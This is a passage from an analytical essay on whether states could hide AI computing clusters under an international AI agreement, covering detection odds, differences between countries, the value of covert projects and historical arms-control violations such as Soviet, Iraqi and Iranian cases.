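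The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence against the idea that a large staff quickly gives a secret project away. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972, then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is only one case, though, from a police state before commercial satellites and smartphones.

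*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will make technical intelligence cheap, flood the world with disinformation and perhaps undermine secure electronic communications. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use crime-prediction tools to work out where foreign officers will meet their agents. China may already be moving that way. According to NewsNation's *‘No surprise’ Chinese spies using AI*, the New York Times reported that China's main intelligence agency has an AI system that tracks American spies, and that its officers had asked for instant dossiers on people of interest. If such systems work, they would reduce the odds of finding a Chinese cluster through human sources, which matter most when satellites and chip counts fail.

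### How yearly risk accumulates

A cluster that escapes notice in its first year can still come to light in its fifth. If the chance of discovery is *q* in each year and the years are independent, the chance over *T* years is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ.

If a hidden cluster has a 10 percent chance of being found each year, it has about a 41 percent chance of being found within five years (1 − 0.9⁵).

| Yearly chance | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
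|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

The forum commenter's 70 percent therefore means little without a time period. Spread over five years, it is about 21 percent a year, and over ten years, about 11 percent. A government with the break-even probability of 0.44 from the earlier example could run a cluster for about five and a half years at a yearly risk of 10 percent before the cumulative risk passed 0.44. At a yearly risk of 20 percent, it could do so for less than three years.

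The same arithmetic applies to combining different methods. If satellites, chip records and human sources each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a cluster, together they would have a 66 percent chance. Koopmanschap and Barten argue for combining visual searches with records of electricity use for this reason, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. The methods are less independent against a government that controls its utilities, press and airspace, because that control weakens several of them at once.

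The formula probably also overstates long-run risk because some clusters are better hidden than others. Suppose half of all hidden clusters face a 20 percent yearly risk of being found and the other half will never be found. The average risk in the first year is 10 percent. If that rate held every year, other states would find 41 percent of the clusters within five years and 65 percent within ten. But they would actually find only 34 percent and 45 percent, because a cluster that has survived for several years is more likely to be one of the well-hidden ones.

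The risk of discovery is probably highest while chips are moving and builders are on site, and lower once the cluster is running with a settled staff. But satellite companies keep their old images, which Epoch AI uses to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. An intelligence agency that received a tip after construction could do the same for a suspect building. Search methods should also improve, although better algorithms will reduce the number of chips a project needs. If that number falls threefold each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the size at which satellite evidence becomes unreliable.

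### How the odds differ between states

A cluster of a given size would be harder to find in some countries than in others. The next table compares four states on the factors that seem to matter most, and its entries are judgements.

| | United States | China | United Arab Emirates | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Very large | Very large | Small | Small |
| Secrecy | Many public records, free press | Few public records, tight control | Few public records, many foreign workers | Almost closed |
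| Airspace | Closed to rivals | Closed to rivals | Depends on allies for defence | Closed, with weaker defences |
| Industry as cover | Largest in the world | Large | Growing | Almost none |
| AI chipmaking | Leads in design, makes some | Designs and makes a limited number | None | None |
| Foreign intelligence effort | Heavy, from China and Russia | Heavy, led by the United States | Moderate | Heavy, from the United States and South Korea |

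A large territory is less useful for hiding a cluster because satellites can photograph any of it without permission. Aircraft and drones give closer views but need access to the airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can refuse access, which weakens aerial searches against the states most able to run a large hidden facility. Getting records of electricity use also requires help from local utilities, which a cheating government would not allow.

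Existing industry makes a larger difference. A cluster drawing 100 megawatts would use roughly 0.02 percent of average American electricity generation and 0.01 percent of China's, but 3 or 4 percent of North Korea's. One participant in the AI Futures Project's thread also expected the American and Chinese governments to be able to build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could.

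### The United States

An American cluster would be hard to keep secret, but a Chinese analyst would also find it hard to pick out among the many ordinary buildings. The United States has more data centers than any other country, and other industries also draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, about a thousand times what a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw.

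However, most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American, partly because American local governments publish so many records. Permits for backup generators alone can reveal how much power a site expects to use. A classified site might stay out of public records, but its builders, neighbours and suppliers could still talk to a reporter or a member of Congress. Large listed companies own many of the chips and publish their capital spending. If the treaty opened TSMC's production records, China could also compare them with American declarations.

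China could use spies as well as published information to find a hidden cluster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the security of American data centers, their hardware supply chains and their staff. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, it argues that all the large data centers now being built in the United States are vulnerable to Chinese espionage. A hidden cluster might have better security, and a spy would first have to learn that it existed. But the cluster would depend on many of the same suppliers and some of the same people. Soviet agents worked inside the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

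### China

Public records would be much less help in finding a Chinese cluster. Epoch AI says that countries vary in how they publish permits, and that Chinese substations, one of the features its analysts look for, are often inside buildings. Chinese journalists and legislators also could not expose a secret project as freely as American ones.

Chip accounting is also weakest in China. Epoch AI can divide most American-owned chips among named companies, but it assigns Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a single group. Its main figures for Chinese ownership leave out smuggled chips, which have no official owner. China's government may not know where all the smuggled chips are, since reselling them is legal there. An inspector who found fewer chips than expected could not easily tell whether a state programme or years of informal trade explained the gap.

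Two features of China's chip industry, however, make it harder for China to hide a large cluster. Its output is still so small that domestic factories can add little to a hidden stock. Huawei's chips also need more electricity. Epoch AI's figures for the Horinger and Colossus 2 sites imply that 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 210 megawatts with Huawei's hardware and 85 with American hardware. A cluster of Chinese chips would therefore be easier to see from orbit than an American one of equal computing power, and would cross the classifier's 10-megawatt threshold at fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. China could reduce this disadvantage by using foreign chips, but its supply of them is limited.

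Outsiders can already estimate the size of an unconcealed Chinese site. Epoch AI did so with Horinger, but it knew where to look. The United States would have the advantage of a large intelligence budget when searching for a hidden site, and China would be the main target of any search under a treaty.

A cluster of moderate size would probably stay hidden longer in China than in the United States, because fewer people could safely expose it and the count of chips there is less reliable. This is a judgement, since nobody has published odds for both countries. Plan A's percentages assume that China is the one cheating and that American enforcement is competent. Astral Codex Ten says that China could be equally confident about American chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how either country would check what the other did at home.

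### Smaller states

A smaller state's main problem is obtaining chips without leaving a record. It has no domestic production, so it has to import every chip, and the seller knows at least the first buyer. The smuggling cases show that intermediaries can hide where the chips go next, but that investigators often trace them anyway when the quantities are large.

Secrecy at home helps some of these states more than others. North Korea can keep out journalists and isolate its workers, but it has almost no data centers to hide a cluster among, and American and South Korean intelligence agencies watch it constantly. The Emirates have a growing industry and a lot of spare power, but they depend on foreign engineers, suppliers and security guarantees, so American officials might hear of a secret cluster from American companies. A state that nobody suspects might be harder to catch than either, because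 intelligence agencies concentrate on known rivals. A few thousand chips in a friendly country might go unnoticed for years.

Timing also favours the great powers. Washington and Beijing would negotiate the agreement, so they could predict when the first count would happen. The Plan A estimate gives China a year to prepare, and the United States would have at least as much warning. A smaller state that joined later would start with fewer chips, and inspectors would already have begun tracing them.

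## What a hidden cluster would gain a large or a small state

The examples so far assumed that every state would gain the same benefit, *B*, from a hidden cluster that escapes discovery. But 500,000 hidden chips would add little to one country's computing power and give another many times what it already has. Their value also depends on what the agreement allows other states to do in the meantime.

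### What the cluster adds

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China signs the deal and then cheats. A member of the AI Futures Project said the covert project in this branch has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The 500,000 figure is plausible, since it is below Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had already brought into China by the end of 2025.

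In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson writes that before the scenario's deal, the United States has 80 percent of computing power, China has 8 percent and everyone else has 12 percent. The table applies those shares to the 200 million and adds two invented smaller states.

| Owner | Computing power before the deal (H100-equivalents) | Increase from 500,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 160 million | 0.3% |
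| China | 16 million | 3% |
| All other states together | 24 million | 2% |
| A state with 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| A state with 100,000 | 100,000 | 500% |

By this measure, the hidden cluster is worth least to the United States and most to a state that starts with almost no chips. But inspectors keep declared chips from being used for forbidden work, so a government could own 160 million of them and have none available for a forbidden project it wanted to pursue. A hidden cluster is therefore valuable to a great power if unrestricted work on a few chips can overtake restricted work on many.

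A smaller state may have more modest aims, such as breaking into a neighbour's power grid or watching its own dissidents, and a system well short of the best in the world can be good enough for these. The United States would gain nothing from such a system because it already has better ones. But a great power could do more with a lead in AI, since it has the factories, laboratories and armed forces to turn a superior system into military strength. Astral Codex Ten treats bringing other countries into Plan A as a nice gesture, because none of them "really has the ability to do much with AI". That is plausible for a bid to dominate the world, but much less so for a quarrel between neighbours.

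### Why the covert project takes more than a decade

One reader in the AI Futures Project's thread was confused by how long the covert project takes in the Chinese branch. As the reader understood it, the deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence, but the covert project doesn't produce it until about 2044. The reader asked why a year of work would take more than ten years when the project could read everyone else's published algorithms.

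The reply was that computing power drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. In a separate post on further research, the AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team says the covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

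Those two figures roughly reproduce the date that puzzled the reader. If the slowdown follows a power law, a project with *R* times less computing power takes *R*^0.78 times as long, because 10^0.78 is about 6. For *R* = 30 the factor is about 14, so one year of work would take fourteen, and a project that starts in 2030 would finish in 2044. The AI Futures Project's own model is more elaborate, but the date clearly depends heavily on one number set by judgment. At the ends of the 80 percent interval, the factor is 6 or 22. With a factor of 6, the covert project would finish in 2036, four years before Plan A is supposed to end.

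The team says most of its uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. It also makes three assumptions that keep the covert project slow:

- The cheat can't steal a finished model. In the scenario, the participating states are confident about this by January 2030, and the team admits that the plan depends on their eventually agreeing whether such theft is possible.
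- The cheat can't learn much by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The team wants better ways to put a limit on this gain.
- The cheat can't put the legal AI systems to work on its own research, because monitors watch what those systems are doing.

If the first assumption failed, a hidden cluster could start with a model that would otherwise have taken years to develop. China would gain a lot from this, and a state that could never have trained such a model would gain far more.

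Taking its assumptions together, the Plan A team estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project would reach TED-AI, its term for a system that outperforms top human experts, undetected before 2040. It puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at around 50 percent. The team is therefore much more worried about the agreement collapsing than about someone secretly winning under it.

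A long project also raises the other parts of the concealment penalty. At a 10 percent yearly risk of discovery, other states would find 77 percent of such projects within fourteen years, compared with 47 percent within six. Chips also wear out. If most last only about five years, keeping 500,000 running for fourteen years would take about 1.4 million, and the cheating state would have to stockpile spares before the deal or keep smuggling them in.

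### How the agreement changes the gain

Plan A lets declared computing power grow and both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together. According to Davidson, the total increases about a hundredfold by 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. A hidden stock that stayed at 500,000 would fall from one part in 400 of the world's computing power to one in 40,000 by 2033 and one in four million by 2040. Anything it produced would enter a world full of much larger lawful AI systems, many of them working on defence.

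The cap stops rising before 2040, however. In the mid-2030s, as Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the two governments stop at AI systems about as capable as the most brilliant people and spend the following years learning to make stronger ones safe. During that pause, a hidden project can catch up in capability, though not in the number of systems it can run. It can also exceed the permitted level, which no declared project may do. Plan A is therefore most vulnerable to a hidden cluster in its last years, and a covert project that finished in 2036 instead of 2044 would be ready in the middle of them.

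In a partial answer to the baffled reader, the team said that by 2040 the parties would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to lie detectors and methods of checking AI systems without exposing their owners' secrets. Neither technology is ready for this use. One author estimated a roughly two-thirds chance that such a world would have suitable lie detectors.

Davidson leans towards starting with a different agreement, which would ban new chip factories and data centers and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Legal clusters would then stop growing, so a hidden one would keep its share of one part in 400 for as long as its chips lasted. It would also benefit from more of the world's progress, because that progress would come from software, which is much easier to steal or copy than hardware. Davidson suggests reducing this leakage through better security,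 algorithms that only work at large scale, and software written so closely for the legal chips that it runs badly on a cheater's chips.

A full halt gives the cheat its best position, because no declared project is moving ahead of it. The team conceded this with its example of a covert project that has 100,000 chips and makes its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient during a shutdown. Those chips would then do the work of one to ten million at 2030 efficiency. The comparison of 500,000 chips to a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's supply implies that such a laboratory had about 15 million before the deal. At the upper end, the cheat would be approaching the position the leading companies held when they were about a year away from superintelligence.

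Other commenters thought a cheat's position would weaken over the course of a halt. One expected uncounted chips to become scarcer as they wore out, governments offered to buy them back, and new leaders or staff found the secret intolerable. The proposal to dismantle the industry estimated that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced systems again. Its author counted this delay as an advantage because a broken deal would not restart the race at once, but did not discuss how the delay would also help a cheat. States that found a hidden cluster could not respond by racing it, so they would have to stop it by pressure or force, or accept its lead.

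| Agreement | Legal computing power | Share held by 500,000 hidden chips | What the cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, rising cap | Grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 | 1 in 400, falling to 1 in 4 million | Little, unless it overtakes during the late pause |
| Davidson's alternative | Frozen | About 1 in 400 | More, because better software leaks to it |
| Full halt | Frozen or destroyed, with no frontier work | The only active frontier project | Possibly the world lead, after many years |

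A halt also narrows the difference between what large and small states would gain from a hidden cluster. Under a rising cap, the United States and China can legally use AI systems far better than any a hidden cluster could produce. After a halt, neither would have such systems, so 100,000 hidden chips would give a great power and a smaller state the same lead over everyone else. The great power would still have more researchers to run the project and more industry to exploit it.

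### When the same capability needs fewer chips

All these comparisons measure a project by its chips, which is reasonable only while capability depends mainly on computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms. He also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high.

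A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which even Pakistan might afford, could complete a run of that size in about a year at a third of its rated speed. Of the four draft limits compared at the start, Miotti's and Aguirre's ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations. If Kaplan's figure is right, most of the 2026 Claude models took no more than a tenth of that, so both limits would have allowed them.

However, the final run uses only part of the computing needed to develop a model, because developers reach a good recipe through many experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figure for training implies that a state that somehow had Anthropic's recipe could repeat the final run of most 2026 Claude models with 10,000 chips. Without the recipe, it would need far more chips or many more years.

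Scher and colleagues' figure for algorithmic progress, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, may also be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents would be needed in future years to do work that takes 100,000 today.

| Years from now | Threefold saving a year | Sixfold saving a year |
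|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |

An effort as large relative to its economy as the Manhattan Project would buy North Korea roughly 4,000 H100-equivalents if hiding them tripled their cost. If the computing needed for a given task fell threefold each year, that cluster could do work that now takes 100,000 chips in just under three years. If it fell sixfold each year, the wait would be less than two years. Both rates come from a period of unrestricted research and enormous investment, and an agreement that restricted either the research or the investment would presumably slow progress.

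A small project might also be unable to use many of the improvements. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread estimated, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that meant nine-tenths of the yearly growth rate, a small cluster would improve by about 20 percent a year instead of sixfold. In the early work that Scher cited, two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing than 16 H100s, which seems to conflict with the commenter's estimate. The two figures may be compatible, since the first is a share of the total gain and the second is a share of the number of innovations, however much each one contributed. The AI Futures Project lists the effect of limiting large experiments among the questions it most wants answered, and until it is answered, the dates in the table are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

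No one knows how far the savings could go, either. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's research post assumed that a human brain performs about a thousand trillion operations a second, which is almost exactly the rated speed of one H100. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a hidden cluster of 100,000 of these chips could run the equivalent of 100,000 people. The team replied to a similar point elsewhere that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests the problem is very hard. That is somewhat reassuring about the next few years, but it doesn't establish a minimum number of chips that a dangerous system would need.

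### Whether cheaper capability favours smaller states

A drop in the computing needed to train a dangerous system does little to change what a great power can afford, because it could already pay for the larger cluster. But it does let a great power hide a smaller cluster, which is less likely to be discovered. For a poor state, the drop makes a project possible in the first place. Astral Codex Ten gives the end point of this trend as one of the main reasons not to let Plan A run for too long: once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and a deal between governments that don't trust each other would no longer work.

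Better algorithms do not close the gap between small clusters and large ones. If every chip becomes six times as productive, a declared programme with 400 times as many chips still has 400 times the capacity. Better algorithms therefore help a smaller state reach a fixed level of ability, but give it no advantage in a race. The level it needs may also rise if the target has AI of its own. A neighbour could defend itself with much stronger, permitted AI systems that repair the weaknesses a hidden system finds, but it would not have those systems if the agreement had halted them.

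Smaller states can already get much of what a hidden cluster would give them from models whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A small state that secretly trained its own model now would spend billions to get at most a few months ahead of a free one, and would do better to spend the money on chips to run the free one.

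An agreement would change that calculation. If companies could no longer release better models, the downloaded copies would remain at the last legal level, and governments could not recall them. A hidden cluster could then improve one of these copies instead of training a model from scratch. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread worried that, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research, a newly published technique might make the open models already in circulation dangerously capable. The models and published methods supply expertise that great powers have and smaller states lack, so they add more value to a small state's hidden cluster than to a great power's.

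Plan A would also give smaller states something to lose. By Davidson's figures, countries other than the United States and China would hold 45 percent of the world's computing power in 2040, up from 12 percent before the deal. Astral Codex Ten says they would receive data centers, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. A government that hid a cluster would risk that stake for something worth a tiny fraction as much. The deterrent depends heavily on how the 45 percent is divided, and a hostile or sanctioned state might expect to get none of it.

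Smaller states also have reason to want a hidden cluster as insurance against the deal's collapse. Such a cluster would be worth more after the mutual destruction of declared chips threatened under Plan A. But Davidson notes that each country also keeps a reserve in what he calls cold storage, equal to its stock before the deal and safe from that destruction. The United States would still have its 160 million H100-equivalents and China its 16 million, so neither would gain much from hiding another 500,000. A state with a hidden cluster but no reserve might have almost the only working chips in its region.

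### Hidden nuclear tests

The best-known argument that the states most able to cheat gain the least from doing so comes from the debate over banning nuclear tests. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about detecting small secret explosions. A National Academy of Sciences committee examined those doubts in its 2002 report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and judged that no state could confidently hide an underground explosion above one or two kilotons, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

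The committee also found that tests below that size would add little to the threat posed by the countries best able to hide them, which already had advanced weapons of several types. Less experienced countries could build some weapons without testing, but to master better ones they would need more and larger tests than they could hide.

Ten years later the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, returned to the subject in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Its committee thought Russia and China were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon that went beyond their test experience without several explosions of more than a kiloton. Other states would need tests of that size to have confidence in a modern thermonuclear bomb. With enough resources, American and international monitoring would probably detect such tests even if the tester tried to muffle them.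 The committee was reassured because the tests that would change the military balance were larger than those a state could hide. It did not claim that small tests were useless or that monitors would catch all of them.

A hidden cluster under a rising cap resembles this case. The great powers can hide the most computing power, but they gain little from it because the AI systems they build legally are already better than anything the cluster would produce. A smaller state that needed 100,000 chips would be like the inexperienced tester, because it could not hide a cluster that large.

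The first half of the argument fails under a halt. The United States and Russia had little to gain from secret testing because the treaty let them keep the weapons they had developed through earlier tests. No state yet has the superintelligent system that an AI agreement would forbid, so a great power that built one in secret would gain an entirely new capability.

The second half weakens with time under any agreement. A state needs fewer chips each year to reach a particular AI capability, and the public models and research it can start from may keep improving. The largest cluster that a smaller state could hide might be useless when the agreement begins but sufficient a few years later. Thermonuclear bombs have not become easier to hide in this way, because even with better design methods, a state still has to test them with a large explosion that monitors can probably detect.

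## What large and small states have faced when caught cheating

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in "After Detection—What?" that detecting a treaty violation deters nobody unless a response follows. The United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret explosion. Iklé also asked how a violator might avoid punishment. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes his warning about a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

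Iklé's RAND study from the year before, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), covers four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. He expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop the sanctions to protect its other interests.

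Restoring the old situation is a weak deterrent too. If the worst outcome for a cheat is to end up where it would have been without a treaty, it has little reason not to try. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". This puts the loss *S* in the earlier inequality near zero, which doubled the example state's break-even detection probability. Deterrence therefore needs a response that leaves the cheat worse off than before. Iklé warned that such a response would also burden the injured country with higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race.

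### Seven violations

The best-documented violations by a state comparable to today's United States or China are Soviet and Russian. The Soviet Union had a large budget, its own supply of military technology and a nuclear arsenal that made an attack on it almost unthinkable. The table compares three Soviet and Russian violations with four by smaller states. The years are approximate and run from the start of the work to its discovery.

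| Violation | Cost | Years hidden | How others found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | No agreed figure | 16 | A defector, 1989 | Private complaints, no sanctions |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | No agreed figure | 4 | American satellites, 1983 | Washington held up a new treaty, and Moscow dismantled the radar |
| Russian 9M729 missile | Unknown | 5 | American intelligence, by 2013 | Minor sanctions, then the end of the treaty |
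| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Estimates reach $10 billion | 10 | A defector and inspectors, 1991 | Inspectors destroyed the programme |
| Syrian reactor | Unknown | 6 | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | Israel bombed it |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | Over $100 billion by 2013, mostly lost trade and investment | 17 | An exile group and foreign intelligence, 2002 | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal and two wars |
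| North Korean plutonium | A few billion dollars for the whole weapons programme | 3 | Inspectors' samples, 1992 | A deal, then withdrawal, nuclear tests and sanctions |

### What happened to Moscow

The biological programme nearly came to light in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. After the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and exposed the programme, London and Washington complained to Mikhail Gorbachev privately because neither wanted to embarrass a leader who was helping to end the Cold War. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

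Iklé had predicted that an injured country might hold back for such reasons. The United States was also not going to rebuild its own biological weapons in response. Roberts points out that it had given them up in 1969 because it saw little deterrent value in them.

The Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence, but Moscow built this one deep inside Siberia. It could hardly hide so large a building from satellites, so it lied about the purpose, saying the radar would track objects in space. In 1988 Washington said it could not conclude any new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach the next year, and the Soviet Union took the radar down.

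This is the clearest success for punishment among the three cases, but the only punishment was a threat to withhold something Moscow wanted, and success took six years and a new Soviet leader. During those years Malcolm Wallop, a Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the American debate on Soviet violations was full of "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia" and ignored the state of America's own forces.

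Russia's 9M729 is a cruise missile that, according to the United States, flies farther than the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed. Russia began testing it around 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and put two Russian companies on an export blacklist in 2017. Russia denied the accusation and deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, but took nearly five more years to station a comparable launcher abroad, in the Philippines. Russia therefore kept the benefit of its violation after being caught, and had it for several years before the United States responded in kind.

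### What happened to smaller states

In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that international inspectors knew about. Iraq then moved to secret uranium enrichment, some of it at the same site that inspectors kept visiting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the inspection system of the time focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Foreign intelligence also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. The American-led coalition had two on its target list when it began bombing in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty.

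Iraq lost its nuclear programme because it invaded Kuwait and was defeated in the war that followed. The UN imposed sanctions over the invasion before anyone knew the scale of the enrichment work, and kept them for more than a decade, partly to enforce disarmament. The case therefore shows how severely other states can punish a defeated country, but not whether they would have gone to war over the enrichment alone.

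Israel bombed a hidden, almost finished nuclear reactor in Syria in September 2007, after its intelligence service obtained photographs of the interior. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who studies how states acquire nuclear weapons, told MIT News that Bashar al-Assad had been within weeks of finishing it. Narang adds that leaders in this position often expect to lose the programme but stay in power. Assad ruled for another 17 years, until rebels overthrew him for other reasons. The UN nuclear agency, the IAEA, referred Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council took no action.

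Iran has suffered more than any other state in the table. After an exile group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. A 2015 deal limited enrichment until the United States abandoned it in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again on February 28, 2026, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that nuclear facilities were also hit in the 2026 war.

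Yet other governments know less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before the strikes. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA has been unable since June 2025 to check Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which inspectors would normally do every month. The stockpile was last estimated at 440.9 kilograms, which could make up to ten bombs if enriched further. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information.

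Bombing Iran as punishment has made detection harder. Iran declared an enrichment plant on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the strikes targeted. Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on November 19.

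North Korea's violation came to light sooner than any other in the table. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The Clinton administration considered bombing the nuclear site, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul, so the administration negotiated a freeze instead. Roberts reports that the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea to accept a freeze. The freeze collapsed after Washington accused North Korea of secret enrichment in 2002. North Korea was able to get a bomb partly because it was hard to punish even before it had one.

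### Whether expense stopped anyone

None of the four smaller states gave up because it ran out of money. North Korea carried on through a famine in the 1990s, and Iraq enriched uranium during and after a ruinous war with Iran. Iran persisted after losing over $100 billion in oil revenue and foreign investment, according to an estimate published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2013. The losses from sanctions were probably far larger than the cost of the equipment, so a government willing to accept those losses if caught was unlikely to refuse to pay several times as much to keep its program secret.

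Management seems to have been a bigger obstacle than money. Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that dictators who rule weak states personally often lack the institutions needed to run a nuclear weapons programme, even with a lot of foreign help. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* finds that recent projects have taken longer and failed more often than early ones. If technical difficulty explained success or failure, the reverse should be true, because the technology is now older and better known.

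IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) quotes Narang's view that hiding a weapons programme causes "inefficiencies" and gives other states time to find it. The extra cost of hiding may therefore matter more for the delay it causes than for the money spent.

Cost was a motive for cheating in the Krasnoyarsk case. A lawful site would have required building on permafrost in the far north, and later accounts by Soviet officials suggest that the leadership chose the inland site largely because it was cheaper and quicker. A rich state may break a rule to save money even when it can afford to comply.

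The argument that price, or at least scarcity, deters smaller states is stronger for AI chips than for uranium. Iraq, Iran and North Korea could mine or buy uranium and eventually make their own enrichment equipment. None of them can make an advanced AI chip, and no poor state is close. North Korea's persistence shows that a determined government will find money, but not that it could obtain 100,000 chips.

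### How long secrecy lasted

The median time to discovery in the table is six years. If every violation faced the same constant risk, the yearly chance of discovery would be about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent in several earlier examples. But the sample is only seven famous cases, all of which were discovered, so the rate for all violations is probably lower. The table shows no clear advantage for large states. The Soviet and Russian violations took 4, 5 and 16 years to discover, and the others took 3, 6, 10 and 17.

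What a state was hiding seems to have mattered more than the size of the state. The radar was enormous and the missile had to fly, so both were visible from outside. Biological work and early enrichment took place in ordinary-looking buildings, and people exposed them. A hidden cluster probably falls between the two, since it gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity but never has to leave the building.

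Baker is more encouraging about what good verification can do. After Iraq, governments gave nuclear inspectors stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. Baker examined the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of agreement (nuclear nonproliferation, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans) and found no known major failure in any of them. However, these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which they detected. On-site inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so American intelligence had to find the 9M729 missile without them. The lesson for AI is mixed because verification improved greatly, but only after the conspicuous failure in Iraq.

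### Why states that could not be stopped still hid

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) distinguishes four ways of pursuing a nuclear bomb. A sprinter builds as fast as it can. A hider tries to finish before anyone notices. A state in "sheltered pursuit" relies on a powerful ally to protect it while it builds. A hedger prepares what it would need for a bomb but stops short of building one.

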